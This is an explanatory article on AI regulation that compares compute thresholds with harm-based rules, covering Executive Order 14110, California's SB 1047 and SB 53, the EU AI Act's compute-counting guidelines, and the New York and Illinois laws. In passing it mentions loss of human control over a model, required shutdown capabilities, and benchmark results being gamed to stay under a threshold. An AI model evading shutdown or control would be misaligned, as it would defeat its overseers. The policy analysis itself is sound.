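# Compute Thresholds and Harm-Based Rules in AI Regulation

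## What an AI law can attach to

Some artificial intelligence (AI) laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, regardless of how the models are later used. California and New York both have laws based on compute thresholds. Other laws, called harm-based rules, apply to particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or imitating a politician's voice, regardless of the model's size. Colorado passed a prominent harm-based law in 2024. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rules, and lawmakers still argue over which should have priority.

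### The parts of a rule

Any regulatory rule has four parts. The trigger is the fact that puts someone under a legal duty. The duty-holder is the person or company that owes the duty. The duty is what they must or must not do. Enforcement covers who can act against them if they fail, and with what penalty.

Legislators choose what triggers an AI law separately from the duties it imposes, although debates often treat the two as one. A legislature can use computation to pick out a few companies and then impose duties that have little to do with computation, such as protecting whistleblowers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that a statute could be triggered by a property of a model and still regulate the company's risky activities generally, including those that don't concern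 that model.

Many triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. American law has many of them. Federal labour law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve pays closer attention to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Any threshold will misclassify some cases, because it divides a continuous risk at one point (a bank does not become dangerous at exactly $250 billion) and relies on what regulators can measure in place of what they worry about.

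For AI, Bommasani and colleagues list four sorts of quantity that a threshold could use:

- a property of the developer, such as headcount or revenue (California's current law singles out developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025));
- the cost of making the model, in money or computation;
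- a property of the finished model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- the model's impact, such as how many businesses use it, or whether they use it in hiring.

Before training a model, a developer can estimate how much computation it will take, but the developer can test the finished model only after training and learns about its impact only after release. This timing limits which duties a law can sensibly attach to each. A rule on handling training data, for example, does little good if the developer finds out after release that the rule applied.

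Harm-based rules usually describe a use of AI instead of setting a number. A description is closer to the harm, but lawyers can argue for years about what it covers, whereas a company can work out which side of a number it is on. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have applied to AI decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to things like banking, insurance or a job. Developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses would have had to write risk-management plans and impact assessments. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

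### Compute, models and the people responsible

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed corresponds to the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The abbreviation FLOPs, used here for the total number of operations, is easily confused with that rate. Ball and Ramakrishnan mistakenly define it as operations per second, and so does *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic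 and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A computing cluster running at its top speed of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Deciding which operations to include in the total is harder than the definition suggests.

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. Lawmakers use several overlapping terms for the large, versatile models that worry them most. The EU defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different downstream products. The definition, which Aspen Digital reproduces, excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The EU reserves its heavier duties for general-purpose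 models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable of them. US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that such terms are not synonyms, though all of them are meant to cover the most advanced systems.

The developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people. If a software firm sells a hospital a tool for screening applicants for nursing jobs, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. One company can be both. Compute thresholds mostly apply to developers, because they train the models, while harm-based rules often apply to deployers, who may know very little about how the tool works.

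### Two families of harm

The harms that these laws address fall roughly into two groups. The first is rare, very large-scale events, such as a biological weapon attack that a model helped someone prepare or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. US state laws call the danger of such events catastrophic risk and set the threshold at mass casualties or about a billion dollars of damage from one incident. The second is smaller, more common harms, such as a tenant-screening program rejecting applicants from one racial group more often than others, or a fabricated recording misleading voters the week before an election. Some of these harms affect individuals, and others affect public debate.

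Common harms leave victims whom researchers can count and who can sometimes sue. A regulator who waits for similar evidence of catastrophic harm will act too late. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from October 2024, described the large-scale dangers as "anticipated" risks, arising from abilities that models did not yet have but might soon develop. For cyberattacks, that description soon became outdated. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that, according to CSIS, could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help.

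AI laws do not match catastrophes to big models and everyday unfairness to small ones. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models, for example, covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A frontier model used to rank job applicants can also treat people unfairly.

### Executive Order 14110

The first compute threshold to take effect in AI policy came in Executive Order 14110, which dealt with both families of rules. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Under a defence-production statute, he told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on their work on "dual-use foundation models". The reports had to cover planned and current training, the security of the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model), and the results of red-team tests, in which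 testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model mostly by whether it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. That is hard to establish before anyone has built the model. So, until the Secretary set technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters, those with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

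Other parts of the order dealt with common harms and had no compute threshold. The Department of Labor was to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the housing department was to publish guidance on tenant screening. The Commerce Department was to study ways of labelling and detecting synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters. These provisions were also weaker, since the compute threshold imposed a reporting duty on private companies, while most of the hiring, housing and labelling provisions told agencies to write guidance or encouraged them to consider using powers they already had.

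The order lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). Most state bills on frontier models still use the order's threshold of 10^26 as their reference point, according to CSIS.

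### SB 1047 and the veto

California nearly enacted a much heavier law based on that number. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and both houses passed it in August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, where that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning they trained it further on new data, if they used at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute figures.

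Most of the duties fell on developers. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included comparable damage from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

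The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. Auditors faced penalties for misrepresentation. The Attorney General could sue. If a developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

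Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he wrote that the central question was whether regulation should follow the cost and number of computations behind a model or "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". His objections call for different remedies. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so, in which case the bill would give the public a false sense of security. Addressing that concern requires a better way of identifying dangerous models. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it held large systems to strict standards even for basic functions. Because the setting depends on the deployer, meeting this objection requires a different trigger, and probably a different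 duty-holder, rather than a finer measurement of the model.

The bill used both compute and actual risk, although Newsom presented them as alternatives. Compute determined which developers had to plan and test, while the ban on release depended on whether a particular model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer defended this two-stage design a month after the veto, arguing that without a first filter every new model would need testing that start-ups could not afford. The same article conceded that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery. Newsom still had a point about burden, because the shutdown capability, the protocol and the yearly audit would have applied to every covered model, including one that turned out to be harmless.

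Newsom supported some AI regulation. By his own count, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the thirty days before the veto. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) noted that three of them dealt with AI-generated election content, especially deepfakes. Colorado had passed its anti-discrimination act, SB 205, that May, and before the veto the legal blog Inside Global Tech predicted that the two states' bills would become rival de facto standards for the country. Newsom also commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, who concluded that training compute should not be used alone and works best as an easy first screen. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis called "much narrower than its predecessor", became law in 2025 and kept the 10^26 threshold.

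### Four test cases

Four imagined cases show where the different triggers fall:

1. A small résumé-screening model. A software firm trains it on past hiring records, and an employer uses it to score applicants and decide whom to interview. It can do nothing else.
2. A general-purpose model that a large AI company trains with 3×10^26 FLOP. It writes, programs and answers questions on almost any subject, and other businesses build products on it.
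3. A small model distilled from the large one. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, so that it gains much of the larger one's ability at lower cost.
4. A cloned voice of a candidate. Someone feeds recordings of the candidate's speeches into a voice generator and uses the result in phone calls to voters, who hear the candidate say things the candidate never said.

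## How training compute is counted and why lawmakers chose it

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. For most language models, the first method requires only one multiplication, which the developer can do before training starts.

### Counting from parameters and data

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers train it on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, the training compute C, in FLOP, is roughly:

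C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains why the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For each layer, the software has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as much work as the layer's forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds four operations, for a total of six.

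Some software counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, because chips usually perform the pair in one step. Epoch AI counts them as two, to match how chip makers rate their products. A developer who counted them as one would report half as much compute for the same model.

OpenAI did this calculation for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) and got 3.14×10^23 FLOP, using an exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. The table uses the rounded parameter count, and adds Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and a hypothetical model just over the threshold in US state laws.

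| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6ND | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15×10^23 | 10^23 (EU, general-purpose model) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) |
| Imaginary model | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02×10^26 | 10^26 (US states, frontier model) |

Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the model's size. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the model's training compute at 3.7×10^23 operations, slightly more than GPT-3's. Developers choose how to balance size and data, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated the best balance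 for a given amount of compute. One of its methods pairs a trillion parameters with 26.5 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.59×10^26 operations. The imaginary model is trained on less data than that and still exceeds 10^26.

The formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which typically made up less than 10 percent of the total for the models OpenAI was analysing. A bigger problem is that it assumes a dense model, in which every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and *UberWeb* and Epoch AI's *Estimation* both follow the usual practice of counting only those. The open model Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token, so the formula gives 1.3×10^24 FLOP for its 17 trillion training tokens. Counting all 400 billion by mistake would give 4.1×10^25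 FLOP, which is well over the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

### Counting from chips and hours

The second method needs no information about the model's design:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30 to 50 percent for large training runs.

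The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, that makes about 10^23 FLOP. The imaginary model's 1.02×10^26 FLOP would take about 72 million chip-hours on Nvidia's newer H100s, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 40 percent utilisation. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish in about a hundred days.

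Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. If they assume 30 percent and the real figure was 50, their estimate will be 40 percent too low. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it knows enough about the model, but often it doesn't. For OpenAI's GPT-4 it had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and it gives such estimates a margin of error of a factor of 31 in either direction. The US state threshold is only ten times the EU's, so an estimate that uncertain can't establish which of the two a model has passed. The developer has much better figures, and regulators largely depend on getting them.

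### What the European Commission counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring it under the heavier duties for systemic risk. The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of general data. The Commission published more detailed guidelines on 18 July 2025. They don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

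The general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples on both sides:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters, such as pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming that only measure the model |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public can't get, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
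| The training behind any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during later training |
| | Research and failed experiments that help only by teaching the staff something |

If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, since it needed them to find the ten. In distillation, the developer counts the compute a larger model uses to write training text for a smaller one, but not the compute used to train the larger model. For example, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier table took 1.02×10^26 operations to train. If it writes a trillion tokens of private training text for a smaller model, it adds only 2×10^24 operations to the smaller model's total, because writing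 needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token.

Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones, because the model has to write the answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each token the model writes, two for writing it and six for learning from it. A common variant also runs each answer through a reference copy of the model, which raises the total to ten. The compute used to write the answers should count under the Commission's general rule, since the model couldn't improve without them. A developer who counted only six operations per parameter for every token would therefore report too little.

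Developers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent, but they must document their assumptions. The margin matters most near the threshold, because a developer that honestly estimates 8×10^24 could have used 1.04×10^25. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, aren't much concerned by this imprecision. When they wrote, the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, which is about 30 percent every ten weeks.

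The Commission also uses compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act's definition refers to a "wide range of distinct tasks", which is hard for a small developer to check. The guidelines therefore take it as an indication that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Only operations that directly update parameters count towards this lower figure, so generating synthetic data doesn't count.

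The figure comes from a recital that describes models with at least a billion parameters as general. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that their training compute ranged from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23. Its draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the number after deciding that some of its original examples, models that universities and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

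The Commission accepts that the indication can be wrong in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, although it generates text, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose. The résumé-screening model in the first test case would meet neither the compute threshold nor the requirement of generality, because it is small and can do only one thing.

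A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that the model will pass it. Because companies allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring the total, even after release. The Commission treats everything the same developer later does to a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so a series of upgrades can make it exceed the threshold.

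Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model, as if it had developed a new one, when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the 6ND formula puts the threshold at a third of the original number of training tokens, or about 5.2 trillion. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed figure for fine-tuning. The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed figure would have treated large and small models differently.

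If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original total, the rule uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3×10^24 for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, for the largest models, a company that doesn't know how much compute the original took faces a lower limit than one that does. The rule applies to almost nobody yet. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to reach the limit and described the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

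### The shorter wording of the US state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in nearly identical words. The threshold is 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid it by training with whole numbers. Under California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes the first round of training and any compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the clause. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois law in the same terms in its client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

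New York's original law covered only models that exceeded the compute threshold and had cost more than $100 million, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended version dropped the cost test and adopted California's definition.

Suppose a developer spends 8×10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the developer has a frontier model under the state laws. But the definitions in those laws don't mention synthetic data, discarded examples or margins of error. If the developer had skipped reinforcement learning and used the 3×10^25 FLOP to generate private training text, the Commission would count that compute, but whether it counts under California's law is arguable.

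The clause is also unclear about companies that fine-tune other people's models. The total includes the original training run, so even a light modification of a frontier model seems to produce another frontier model. However, California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power themselves. Together, the definitions probably exclude a start-up that uses 10^22 FLOP to adapt a larger company's model. Excluding it would be sensible, but the EU's one-third rule does so with much less need for interpretation.

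### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the most suitable measure for finding general-purpose models that need scrutiny. Their first reason is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's loss falls as training compute increases. Loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers, and models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its mistakes spread further because more people rely on it.

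Compute is also a single number that a company can work out cheaply, as the 6ND formula shows. It is hard to game. A developer who wants to stay under a limit on benchmark scores could make the model do badly on that benchmark and leave its other abilities intact. A developer who uses less compute, with the same methods, gets a weaker model. (Better methods do let developers do more with less, which gradually undermines any fixed number.)

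The strongest reason to use training compute is probably that companies can estimate it in advance. A company planning a hundred-day run on 30,000 chips knows roughly how much compute it will use long before it has test scores or users to count. This matters because some precautions are only useful if they start early. For example, thieves can steal a model's weights during training, so a rule requiring good security has to apply by then.

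Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can report that without seeing the customer's data or designs. But the cloud company would still need to know the utilisation, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to check its figure.

The last argument for a compute threshold is that a high one spares small firms and universities, which can't afford that much compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 training run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 run about $7 million. They assumed a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and left out salaries and the experiments before the final run. A fixed threshold spares fewer companies as compute gets cheaper. By the estimate they cite, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continued,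 a 10^26 run would cost $7 million after about seven years, and companies that the threshold now spares could afford one.

Lawmakers have given similar reasons. The European Commission wrote that compute combines model size and the amount of data into one number that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. Few of the obvious alternatives to compute would do well on all three criteria.

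Unlike these lawmakers, Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They give three reasons: scaling laws describe pre-training, later training usually added about 1 percent to the total (14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and developers who fine-tune the same model repeatedly would have to keep recalculating. The second reason is weaker now because developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning since 2024. If later training is a large part of the total, leaving it out would let a developer stay below a threshold by moving work out of pre-training and into later stages. The third reason still applies to companies that modify other people's models, though the Commission's one-third rule largely deals with it.

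### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute to identify which models need attention. A developer whose model passed the compute threshold would have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler reason that a crude measure should lead only to duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, and that expensive or permanent duties should depend on a more precise one.

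In the second test case, a large company plans to train a model with 3×10^26 FLOP. The company tells the regulator about its plans and secures the weights. When the model is ready, testers measure whether it could, for instance, guide an untrained person through the production of a dangerous virus. The company has to add safeguards if it could, and can drop any precautions that proved unnecessary if it couldn't. A start-up training a model with 10^22 FLOP doesn't have to do any of this, and the regulator doesn't have to review its paperwork.

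Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide when a full risk assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The AI Act has the same structure, though the first stage is only a presumption. Legally, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can try to show, using benchmark results or forecasts, that the model doesn't have such capabilities. The developer must provide the evidence and comply with the heavier duties while the European Commission considers the case. Pointing to safeguards won't help, because the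 Commission believes a model still poses the risks that its safeguards are meant to control.

SB 1047 fit Heim and Koessler's design less well because it required a shutdown capability and yearly audits based on compute alone. They would allow only a few precautionary measures at that stage.

A second stage of testing can show that a model exceeding the compute threshold is harmless, with some wasted effort, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The distilled model in the third test case could be one of these. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

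### What the defenders concede

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose and the errors accumulate. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while using very little compute themselves. The danger an ability poses also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and could require another law.

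For some harms, compute is the wrong thing to measure. Heim and Koessler say that lawmakers should deal with bias and discrimination in education, hiring and public services partly through rules on how organisations use AI, and that compute thresholds will usually make no sense for such rules. No plausible threshold would cover the résumé-screening model, for example. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover thousands of harmless programs, and it still wouldn't measure whether the model treats applicants fairly, which depends on the hiring records used to train it and on what the employer does with the scores. Breaches of copyright and privacy can come from general-purpose models of any size, so Heim and Koessler would apply copyright and privacy rules to all of them. They would not use compute at all in criminal law or the law on compensation for injuries. In a complete set of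 AI laws, they write, most requirements should not depend on training compute.

The same is true of non-consensual sexual imagery, as Transformer conceded. The image generator in the Commission's example took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the threshold in the state laws. Even a threshold low enough to include it would target the harm poorly, because the harm comes from depicting a real person who hasn't agreed to it, and the same model can produce any number of harmless pictures.

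## What the compute-based laws require and what they have produced

Four laws now use training compute to determine which developers have safety duties: the EU's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. All four require the largest developers to write down how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents. None requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. As of December 2026, only the EU's law and California's are in force.

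| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger (FLOP) | 10^25, as a presumption | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue needed for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Safety framework | Goes to the regulator, under the Code of Practice | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 |
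| Outside checks | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Yearly audit, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
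| Start date | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation and have a policy on copyright. If the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, and the company can't rebut the presumption of systemic risk, the company must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act gives almost no detail on how to do any of this. According to CSIS, legislators kept the wording broad because the technology was so new, and left the specifics to a Code of Practice.

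Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. As *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains, the Act lets companies use the Code to show that they comply, and those that don't sign have to convince the Commission by other means. Most of the large American developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

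That chapter names four risks that a signatory must assess for every covered model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company sets its own limit for each risk in advance and may go ahead with a model only if the risks stay within those limits. Before release, it sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It publishes a summary only where doing so would help to assess or reduce the risk. In the American states, developers publish the framework itself on their websites, and the regulator receives fairly little that the public can't also read.

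During the drafting of the Code, companies complained that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text requires outside evaluators unless a company's model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified experts. Few people can test a frontier model for, say, its usefulness to a bioweapons programme, so the second exception could apply often.

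The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

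### California's two tiers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report when releasing it, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns. Under the statute's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with more than $500 million in revenue have heavier duties. CSIS describes the law as covering only those developers, but the duties listed above apply regardless of revenue.

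The main requirement is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models that its own staff use. The law doesn't prescribe how a developer must handle these subjects. For example, a developer has to define thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it can set them wherever it likes. Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that there is no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

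The framework still binds the company that wrote it, because failing to follow it is a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. Courts can now enforce promises that used to be voluntary, which gives the company a reason to promise less and in vaguer terms. A developer can change its framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

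A large developer's release report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document many companies already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. The report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without publishing one. To cover that period, the law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

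Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that passed 10^26 and published nothing would be breaking the law but would face no civil penalty under it. New York and Illinois copied this gap. Few small firms can afford such a training run, but a start-up with billions of dollars from investors could, and if it had nothing yet to sell, it would fall below the revenue threshold, which uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

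The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out most of the engineers who build the models, who have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, for instance, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation.

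### What New York and Illinois added

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The final version replaced the state's earlier text with California's definitions and most of California's duties. Some of the remaining differences between the two states' laws are small ones of wording, such as California's requirement that a developer's framework describe how it "approaches" each subject, where New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subject.

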